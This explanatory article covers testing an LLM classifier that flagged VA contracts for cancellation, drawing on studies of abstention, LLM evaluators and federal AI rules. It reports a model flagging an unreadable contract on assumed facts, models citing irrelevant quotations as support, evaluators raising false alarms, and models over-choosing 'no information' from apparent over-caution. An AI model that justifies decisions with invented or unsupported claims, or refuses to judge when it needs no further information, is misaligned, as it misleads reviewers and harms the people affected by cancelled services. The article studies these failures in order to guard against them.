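Searching the model's stated reasons takes even less work. Useful search phrases include "without evidence", "assuming", "no indication", "not specified" and "likely". The testers count the flagged items whose reasons contain at least one of these phrases, then read a sample of those reasons and a sample of the reasons that contain none. A flag whose reason rests on missing text or an assumed purpose should stop the launch. A phrase that appears in almost every reason doesn't help narrow the search, so "direct patient care" would not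 be useful for the VA tool.

The search misses any reason that presents an invented detail as fact. It can also miss a reason supported by a real quotation. Pavlíček and colleagues had models quote a passage for each finding and used software to check that the quotation was genuine. Given only unrelated passages, the models judged the claim that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals to be refuted, quoting an answer about "a prank website called React 365". The quotation was genuine, but its only connection to the claim was the number.

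### What people found when they checked the flags

None of these tests replaces having people read a sample of the tool's real output. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (Relins and Birks, 2026) shows how much difference that can make. Relins and Birks used a small Llama 3 model to estimate how many of 2,977 incident logs from a UK police force contained signs of mental ill health, substance misuse, alcohol dependence or homelessness. For each of these four vulnerabilities, they ran the model five times on each piece of text and combined the answers into "no evidence", "uncertain" or "strong evidence".

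One person reviewed 250 pieces of text, chosen to include many examples of each label. The model had labelled 12.8 per cent of incidents as showing some evidence of substance misuse. Correction lowered this estimate to 5.0 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from 3.7 to 6.5.

A rough version of the correction is easy to do by hand. The model had labelled 88 incidents as strong evidence of substance misuse and 292 as uncertain. In the review, 29 of 34 strong labels had at least some evidence behind them, but only 12 of 50 uncertain ones did, counting a downgraded "uncertain" as no evidence. The corrected number is therefore about

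88 × 29/34 + 292 × 12/50 ≈ 75 + 70 = 145

That is 4.9 per cent of the incidents. Relins and Birks instead resampled the reviewed texts 10,000 times, which also gave them the interval.

Many of the mistakes came from reading too much into a detail, such as treating a stay in a hotel or hospital as a sign of homelessness, and the estimate for homelessness fell from 9.7 to 2.9 per cent. But when the model found no evidence, the reviewer agreed with more than 96 per cent of its labels in each of the four categories. This counts against the idea that models generally flag an item when its record contains no reason to.

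The police task was easier in one important way, because the model had to say only whether the *text* contained evidence. If it contained none, there was a definite answer, and the prompt supplied the wording for it. The VA model had to judge the contract itself, which a blank text can't settle. Rewording a request to ask only about the text could therefore make missing information much easier to handle, though Relins and Birks did not compare the two kinds of question.

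Their correction is of limited use for deciding individual cases because it repairs a total without showing which labels are wrong, and they advise against trusting any single label. The reviewer also worked from the model's labels, which may have encouraged agreement. The model labelled some texts "no evidence" on one run and "strong evidence" on another, so a department should run each test item several times.

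MagicSchool, a US company that makes AI products for schools, had a similar problem with false alarms. It uses language models as evaluators to check its products' answers for faults such as bias, factual errors and missing safety advice. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes how another model re-examined 140,000 failures that the evaluators had reported over six months. It did not confirm 94 per cent of them.

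The team rewrote the instructions to reserve a "fail" for clear and serious faults, and chose the best model for each evaluator. For many evaluators, a fail counted only if the evaluator gave it on every one of several runs. To check that these changes had not simply made the evaluators lenient, the team tested them on two sets of invented cases, one with 2,482 varied examples and one with 570 severe failures that an evaluator should always catch.

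| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Flags on the varied examples | 4,002 | 88 |
| Flags that were correct | 24 (0.6%) | 43 (48.9%) |
| Severe failures caught, by evaluator | 73.3% to 100% | 100% for all 21 |

The pairing is worth copying because a department that tested only for false positives could pass by flagging nothing. A set of plainly wasteful contracts would expose that. The exact figures should be read with more caution because the team tuned the evaluators on the same varied examples it used to report the results. It also audited the earlier flags partly with fixed rules but the later ones entirely by hand.

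The perfect scores on severe failures also come from small samples. The smallest had 12 cases, for which Rohlfs and colleagues give a lower limit of 73.5 per cent, so the evaluator could be missing more than a quarter of such failures. (The table above gives 22.1 per cent for 12 records because it uses a one-sided limit, while they use the stricter two-sided one.)

Neither set tested abstention, since the evaluators could only pass or fail an answer. Requiring several runs to agree wouldn't protect much against blank records. If a model flags a blank contract 99 per cent of the time, five independent runs will all flag it about 95 per cent of the time.

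A department should repeat its tests whenever the model changes, even if its own prompt stays the same. When a vendor upgraded the model behind the company's factual-accuracy evaluator, the share of answers that passed fell from 97 to 11 per cent in a day, although the answers had not got worse.

### What US government rules require

US federal agencies must already test some AI tools before using them. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies, issued it as memorandum M-25-21 on April 3, 2025. It replaced OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, which set its own minimum practices for AI that affects the public's rights and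 safety.

Agencies must design tests that "reflect expected real-world outcomes" and prepare plans to reduce the risks. If they can't inspect a vendor's model, they must test it another way, such as by sending it queries and observing the answers. All the tests above would work without inspecting the model. Before deployment, an agency must also complete an impact assessment covering the quality of the data, and have someone who did not help develop the tool review it. After deployment, the agency must keep monitoring the tool. Agencies had a year to document that they were following these practices, and must stop using any high-impact tool that doesn't comply.

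Vought does not mention blank records or abstention, and sets no pass mark. An agency could satisfy the wording by reporting an accuracy score on complete documents. But if some real records arrive blank or cut short, a test that leaves out such records hardly reflects real-world outcomes.

Agencies can avoid the duty in several ways. Small, temporary pilots are exempt if the agency's chief AI officer certifies them and they meet certain other conditions. The same officer can waive a requirement that would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The largest gap is in the definition, which counts AI as high-impact only if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on matters such as rights, health or access to services. Vought states that a tool can meet this definition whether or not a person oversees the decision.

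The Office of Personnel Management, which sets federal hiring policy, interpreted the definition narrowly in August 2026. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026), it advised that AI output is generally not a principal basis if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the result. Most tools for evaluating job applicants would then be exempt from the testing requirement. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that such a tool could still strongly affect who gets a job.

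The rules were still in force at the end of September 2026, when the Small Business Administration's inspector general criticised the agency for failing to meet several of them. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports a dispute over a pilot tool for detecting fraud in pandemic loans. Managers said the tool was not high-impact, even though it might flag loans as fraudulent, but the inspector general disagreed. Vought's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes detecting fraudulent use of government services, but that presumption also applies only when the output is a principal basis for the decision.

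### The tests applied to the VA tool

The following is a reconstruction based on the published prompt and what reporters learned about the results. Nobody has published tests like these on the VA tool.

| Test | What to run | What the published evidence suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Blank records | Unreadable files, through both passes | At least one failure, the ceiling-lift contract |
| Removing the decisive passage | Equipment contracts with and without the description of the work | Unknown |
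| Reversing the question | The same criteria, asking which contracts to keep | Unknown |
| Adding a label | "Insufficient information" as a further answer in the second pass | Unknown, though the model did write "Not found" in the first pass |
| Flag rate by length | All contracts, sorted by extracted text | Unknown, but every document over 10,000 characters was incomplete |
| Phrases in the reasons | All "munchable" justifications | The search would have found the ceiling-lift contract |

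The blank-record test would have been the quickest. If the ceiling-lift result was typical, the first few blank records would have revealed the problem. If it was rare, even a test with 60 might have missed it, because a model that flags 2 per cent of blank records has about a 30 per cent chance of flagging none of the 60.

If someone had run the phrase search before acting on the list, it would have found this contract, because the model's reason contained both "without evidence" and "assuming". It might also have caught the model's justification for cancelling office internet service, reprinted by Orlando Advocate, which contained the guess that the work "could likely be performed in-house". But it would have missed the medical billing audit that the model labeled essential and flagged anyway, because the reason given there contained no such phrase.

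Cutting documents short probably also caused false negatives. The prompt included instructions to cancel diversity contracts, but the tool flagged very few for that reason. Procurement experts told ProPublica that information about diversity was unlikely to appear in the first few pages. A deletion test that included only needed contracts would not have revealed these errors.

The rules probably would not have required any testing. Lavingia wrote the tool on March 18, 2025, about two weeks before Vought's memorandum, which gave agencies a year to comply. The list of uses presumed to be high-impact does not include cancelling contracts, though the list is not exhaustive and the general definition covers human health and safety. VA could also have argued that employees made the decisions, but that argument would depend on how carefully they reviewed each contract. During the rushed reviews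 before Lavingia arrived, one internal email limited staff's justifications to 255 characters.

The deadline would have made it difficult to label a full sample, because experienced staff were already short of time and would have had to read long contracts. Blank files and a phrase search need almost no labelling. Brandon Roberts, one of the ProPublica journalists, told GIJN that the team could see from the results where the tool had gone wrong, and that "it made a ton of mistakes". Lavingia had the same prompt and results before he passed on the list.

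## What should happen to items that cannot be decided?

A department that finds an undecidable contract must keep it, cancel it, or refer it, which means paying somebody to find the missing information and then decide. Because referral takes staff time, a department that referred every doubtful contract could spend more on searching than it saved. In 1970, C. K. Chow, who studied machines that read printed characters, published a rule for when a machine should decline to classify an item. Engineers call this choice the reject option.

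### Keep, refer or cancel

Let *p* be the probability that VA can do without a contract. Suppose that wrongly cancelling a contract costs 9 units, wrongly keeping one costs 1, and referring one costs 0.5. (Chow charged the same for every error, but the method also works with unequal costs.) If the person who handles a referral always decides correctly, the average costs are

keep: *p*

refer: 0.5

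cancel: 9(1 − *p*)

Keeping an item has a lower expected loss than referring it when *p* is below 0.5. Cancelling has a lower expected loss than referring when 9(1 − *p*) is below 0.5, which means *p* is above 1 − 0.5/9, or about 0.944. The department should refer the item when *p* is between those two values.

| *p* | Keep | Refer | Cancel | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 6.30 | Keep |
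| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 2.70 | Refer |
| 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.72 | Refer |
| 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.27 | Cancel |

Without the option to refer, the department would switch from keeping to cancelling at *p* = 0.9, where both cost 0.9 units. It would have cancelled the contract in the third row. A referral that cost more than 0.9 units would never be worthwhile.

For a blank record, *p* is the share of all contracts that VA can do without, provided blank records are equally common among needed and inessential contracts. If that share is 0.7, the department should refer the contract. If it is 0.3, the department should keep the contract without looking for the file, because the average loss is then 0.3, compared with 0.5 for a search. Cancelling makes sense only if more than 94 per cent of all contracts are inessential.

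The insufficient-information label is still useful despite the result for 0.3, because a department can leave a labelled contract running and somebody can find the blank records later. A search may also take much less than 0.5 units per file. If 400 files are blank because the software can't read scanned pages, one repair could recover them all. At 0.1 units per file, searching is worthwhile at either base rate.

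The department also needs a reliable value for *p*. It would be unwise to ask the model for one, since the models in Tahermazandarani and colleagues' exam were often more than 80 per cent confident in wrong answers. For blank records, staff could estimate *p* by reading a random sample of complete contracts and counting the inessential ones.

If staff can't review every referral, they should start with the contracts on which a review saves most. The saving is the cost of keeping or cancelling the contract, whichever is lower, minus the 0.5 units that a review costs. It is 0.2 units at *p* = 0.7 and peaks at 0.4 units at *p* = 0.9, where keeping and cancelling cost the same.

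### Fewer answers, fewer errors

In selective prediction, a classifier answers some items and declines others. The answer rate and the error rate among answered items together describe the result. The error rate means little without the answer rate, because a classifier could achieve a low error rate by labelling only the easiest contracts.

The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues published for two OpenAI models show how large the trade-off between answering more questions and answering accurately can be. o4-mini answered 97 per cent of the questions, and 21 per cent of its answers were right. GPT-5-mini answered only 37 per cent, and 43 per cent of its answers were right. If a model had decided only 37 per cent of the VA's 76,000 contracts, staff would have had to examine about 48,000 themselves. Both models were answering factual questions from memory, so the numbers for contracts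 would be different.

Joren and colleagues combined a judgement of whether the text was sufficient with the model's own confidence to decide when the model should answer. The share of answers that were correct rose by 2 to 10 per cent. When Gu and colleagues told models to check for missing information first, the models answered slightly fewer complete questions correctly.

### Where to stop a record with missing text

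Adding an insufficient-information label to the classifier's label set takes one line of the prompt. But the model must then use a single answer to judge both whether the text is sufficient and whether the contract is wasteful, so a strong lean towards "munchable" can override any doubt about the text.

The new label also needs a description. In *ROBOTO2*, Chintalapati, Lai and colleagues (2025) describe a system that helps experts judge the quality of clinical trials. The guidance they started from explained only some of the permitted answers. They found that this may push models towards those answers, so they rewrote the guidance to cover every answer. A prompt that describes 33 kinds of work to cancel and mentions "insufficient information" only in passing could have the same problem.

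Another design checks the text before the question of cancellation comes up. Ordinary software counts the characters extracted from the file and stops if there are almost none. A model then receives the contract and the question, without the list of work to cancel, and judges only whether the text is enough to answer. Only contracts that pass both checks go to the classifier. The ceiling-lift record would have failed the character count.

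What happens next depends on why the information is missing:

| What the check finds | Next step |
|---|---|
| No readable text | Repair the extraction or find the original file |
| Text that stops at the character limit | Send the model the rest |
| A whole contract that doesn't settle the question | Ask the office that uses the service |

The contract should keep running in the meantime. If it is about to expire, somebody has to extend it, or the service will end without anyone having decided to end it.

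Fetching more text can help a lot. For each question about a trial, Chintalapati and colleagues gave the model either the paragraphs that best matched the question or the whole report. They scored its answers against those of human experts on a scale where 1 is perfect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 0.60 with one paragraph, 0.65 with three and 0.71 with the whole report. GPT-4o rose from 0.55 with one paragraph to 0.66 with the whole report. But GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older model, fell from 0.58 with one paragraph to 0.53 with five.

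The paragraph search placed passages that an expert had marked as evidence among its top three results only 45.5 per cent of the time, though other passages may sometimes have served just as well. A model that read only three paragraphs could easily have answered "no information" because the relevant passage was elsewhere in the report. The VA tool's limit of 10,000 characters created the same risk.

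### Naming the gap first

In *Knowing What's Missing*, Jain and Garimella (2025) proposed identify-then-verify, a method that asks the model what information is missing and then checks its answer. This tells a reviewer what to look for, which a yes-or-no check of whether the text is sufficient does not.

A small model, Llama-3.1-8B, first processes the question and the text five times, generating a description of the missing information each time. The researchers chose five runs because single runs often contradicted each other, and the disagreement levelled off after four. Software converts the descriptions into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and picks the one closest on average to the others. A larger model, GPT-4o, then searches the text for the supposedly missing information. If it finds the information, the method classes the text as sufficient, and otherwise as insufficient.

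For a contract cut off after its first pages, the first step might produce "the list of equipment covered is missing". If the list is on page two, the second step catches the mistake. If the list really is missing, a clerk knows which attachment to request. The second step mainly prevents needless referrals by correcting cases where the model overlooked something in the text. It helps less when the model fails to flag missing information.

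Jain and Garimella compared the method with a direct check, in which GPT-4o judged sufficiency in one step. The table gives the percentage of correct judgements on five of their eleven question sets. They reported results with a stricter second step for only two of the sets.

| Question set | Direct check | Identify-then-verify | With a strict second step |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 84.0% | 85.2% | |
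| MuSiQue-Full | 59.5% | 72.1% | |
| BBC | 63.9% | 78.8% | |
| SQuAD v2 | 82.9% | 69.5% | 84.1% |
| FaithEval | 78.1% | 57.6% | 90.2% |

The method helped little on HotpotQA, which mostly requires finding stated facts. It helped much more on MuSiQue, which requires longer chains of reasoning, and on open-ended questions about BBC news, although the BBC set had only 264 questions. Part of the improvement may come from extra computation, since the method uses six model calls and the direct check uses one.

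The method lost on SQuAD v2 and FaithEval because GPT-4o applied a looser standard of sufficiency than the benchmarks did. One FaithEval question asks who owns the rail lines in the Australian state of Victoria. The text lists the companies that operate the trains, and GPT-4o accepted this as an answer, reasoning that the operators probably own the lines. The benchmark requires the text to state the owner. When the researchers told GPT-4o to reject such inferences, the method overtook the direct check on both sets.

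The FaithEval score of 90.2 per cent is less impressive than it looks, because a program that always answered "insufficient" would have scored 100 per cent. All the FaithEval questions in this test lacked the necessary information. SQuAD v2 also includes questions that the text does answer, and there the strict version beat the direct check by only 1.2 points. Jain and Garimella report only overall accuracy, so we can't tell how many answerable questions the strict version would send back for more text.

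A department can set the second step differently for each decision. Inferring from a vendor's name that it repairs medical equipment may be enough to justify keeping a contract, but nobody should cancel one based on a similar guess.

### When "no information" leads to a high-risk rating

An insufficient-information label does little good if the next step counts it against the item. Medical researchers who combine the results of many trials often use ROB2, a standard tool, to rate the risk that each trial's result is biased. It has 22 questions, such as whether participants knew which treatment they were getting. The permitted answers are "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" and "no information". Flowcharts convert the answers into a rating of low risk, some concerns or high risk, first for five areas and then for the whole trial.

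Ten of the 22 questions are asked only after certain answers to earlier ones. For seven of the ten, "no information" triggers the extra question just as the unfavourable answer would. Suppose a report doesn't mention whether the people measuring the results knew who had received the treatment. The assessor must ask whether such knowledge could have influenced them, and then whether it probably did. Answering "no information" all three times produces a high-risk rating.

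Chintalapati and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer the questions for 276 trials involving children, and software applied the flowcharts. This process rated 101 trials as high risk. Experts who reviewed and corrected the model's answers rated 47 of the same trials as high risk.

The "no information" answers probably account for some of the difference, but the researchers didn't measure how much. They found that the strongest models chose "no information" too often, and thought this might reflect caution learned in safety training. GPT-3.5 was not one of the strongest models, and its other mistakes could also have raised the ratings.

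The experts' lower figure may also be wrong. Experts rated another 245 trials without a model's help, and the paper's totals imply that they placed 109 of these, or 44 per cent, at high risk, compared with GPT-3.5's 37 per cent. The comparison is rough because the trials were different and only two of the five experts worked on the assisted set. When two experts independently rated the same 20 trials with the system's help, their agreement on individual questions was only fair to moderate.

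Still, it is clear from the questions that a cautious answer at one step can become a severe rating two steps later. The same would happen to contracts if a department added an insufficient-information label and then listed every contract without the "not munchable" label as a candidate for cancellation. Contracts with missing text need a separate list that nobody can use to cancel them.

### When it makes sense to flag an unclear item

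ROB2 treats missing information with suspicion for good reason. Researchers who ran a trial properly can usually describe how they did it, and doctors may treat patients based on the result. If leaving out details led to a favourable rating, a badly run trial could get one that way. A severe rating also doesn't destroy anything, because an assessor can revise it when the researchers supply the missing information.

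Flagging unclear items is sound when a flag only starts a proper review and missing a problem is much worse than doing a review. For example, an insurer's model could be right to flag every unclear claim, as long as a flag meant only that someone should look at the claim.

For contracts, the argument depends on how good the review is. The cost table assumed a perfect reviewer. Let *e* be the share of needed contracts that reviewers wrongly agree to cancel, and suppose that they catch all the inessential ones. Flagging a contract for review then costs

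0.5 + 9(1 − *p*)*e*

For a blank record at *p* = 0.7, the expected cost of flagging is 0.5 + 2.7*e*, compared with 0.7 for keeping the contract. Flagging is therefore better than keeping the contract only if *e* is below about 0.074, meaning that reviewers wrongly approve the cancellation of no more than about seven in every hundred needed contracts.

A department can measure *e* by adding contracts it knows are necessary to the flagged list and counting how many of them the reviewers agree to cancel. It would have to block those cancellations. If it added 39 such contracts and the reviewers agreed to cancel none, it could be 95 per cent confident that *e* was below the limit.

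### What VA's reviewers had to work with

Lavingia's list put the "munchable" contracts at the top and the rest below, with no place for contracts that the model couldn't assess. The ceiling-lift contract would therefore have been listed with those the model had read and classified as inessential. Many people inside VA told ProPublica that they couldn't see who made the final decision to end a contract.

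The best evidence of how much time reviewers had predates the tool. When DOGE picked out contracts early in 2025, VA staff sometimes had little time to defend them, and one recalled being given a few hours. An internal email from that period warned an employee that a contract was on a list for possible termination. Anyone who objected had to send a one-sentence justification of no more than 255 characters up the chain of command, explaining why the contract was essential to the work that the law requires of VA's health service.

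The procedure therefore put the burden of proof on the people who wanted to keep a contract, as the tool's prompt later did. If the person who understood a contract was on leave that day, the lack of a reply could have counted against it. A contract with a blank record would have been at risk first from the model and then from a reviewer who had no time to find the file.

The character limit alone would not have prevented someone from justifying the ceiling-lift contract. "Maintains the ceiling lifts that staff use to reposition patients. A failure could injure patients or employees." is 112 characters long. The limit would have made it harder to justify contracts whose value depends on how VA works, such as the one for its procurement system.

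It is unknown whether the same deadlines and limit applied to Lavingia's list, and VA has described its reviews as careful. The number of contracts alone would have made careful review difficult. Trained experts need at least half an hour to rate one trial with ROB2. If each flagged contract took as long, checking 2,000 of them would have taken 1,000 hours.

### Do people correct the model?

Even with enough time, a reviewer may accept a machine's recommendation without checking it carefully enough, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A written reason can make this worse when it sounds as if the model has read the document.

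The experts in Chintalapati and colleagues' study replaced 42.4 per cent of GPT-3.5's answers and edited 28.7 per cent of its explanations. They were well placed to disagree with the model. They held graduate degrees in relevant fields and had experience of systematic reviews, the screen showed them the paragraphs behind each answer, and correcting answers was part of the task.

That correction rate doesn't show how many errors the experts missed among the 57.6 per cent of answers they accepted. The researchers warn that seeing the model's answers could have influenced the experts, and cite *The LLM Effect* (2024), by Choi and colleagues, as earlier evidence that people who label text can anchor on a model's suggestions. Measuring that influence would require experts to rate the same trials with and without the model, but in this study the two sets of trials didn't overlap.

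The review of humanities grants is at the other extreme. The government could not name one grant that Fox had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT. Fox hadn't read the applications, so had little basis for disagreeing. The two cases differ in too many ways to show what caused the different outcomes, but one difference is that only the experts had the evidence in front of them. A reviewer given a blank record also lacks that evidence until somebody finds the contract.

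A department can lower the risk by showing reviewers the contract first and the model's label only after they have written down their own view. If there is no contract to show, the screen should make that obvious, and the reviewer should be unable to approve a cancellation.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, deals directly with irreversible actions. Under the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a model acting on a user's behalf, for example by sending emails or deleting files, should lean towards caution when the user's goals are unclear. It should minimise "expected irreversible costs" and prefer steps that are easy to undo. In one example, a user asks for help cleaning up an inbox, and the approved response is to suggest archiving old promotional emails instead of deleting them.

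OpenAI published a reorganised version of its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. In that version, honesty includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) points out that the principle on controlling side effects moved from root level, where users and developers can't override it, to user level, where they can override it with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regretted the change but noted that it may make no practical difference. A related rule, also in the October 2025 version, remains at root level. Under this rule, models should treat the side effects of their actions as real unless explicitly told otherwise, even when the task looks like a test.

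These documents state aims, and models can fall short of them. OpenAI acknowledges that its deployed models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec", as KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution*, which the company treats as the final authority on how its Claude models should behave, includes a similar warning. The constitution also applies only to Anthropic's general-access models, and some specialised models don't fully fit it.

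The rules on side effects don't fit a classifier well, because it only writes a label and someone else does the cancelling. They would apply more clearly to a model that could send the termination notice itself. Another passage in OpenAI's 2025 version, on requests whose intent is unclear, fits a classifier better. Under it, the model should give "a robust answer or a safe guess" if it can, state its assumptions, and ask questions where appropriate.

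The ceiling-lift answer met part of this standard, although it came from an older model, months before OpenAI published that version. The model guessed and stated its assumption that the work was administrative. The guess was not safe, because a mistake could have stopped maintenance of equipment that patients depend on. Asking a question would have been better, but Lavingia's label set had no option for that.
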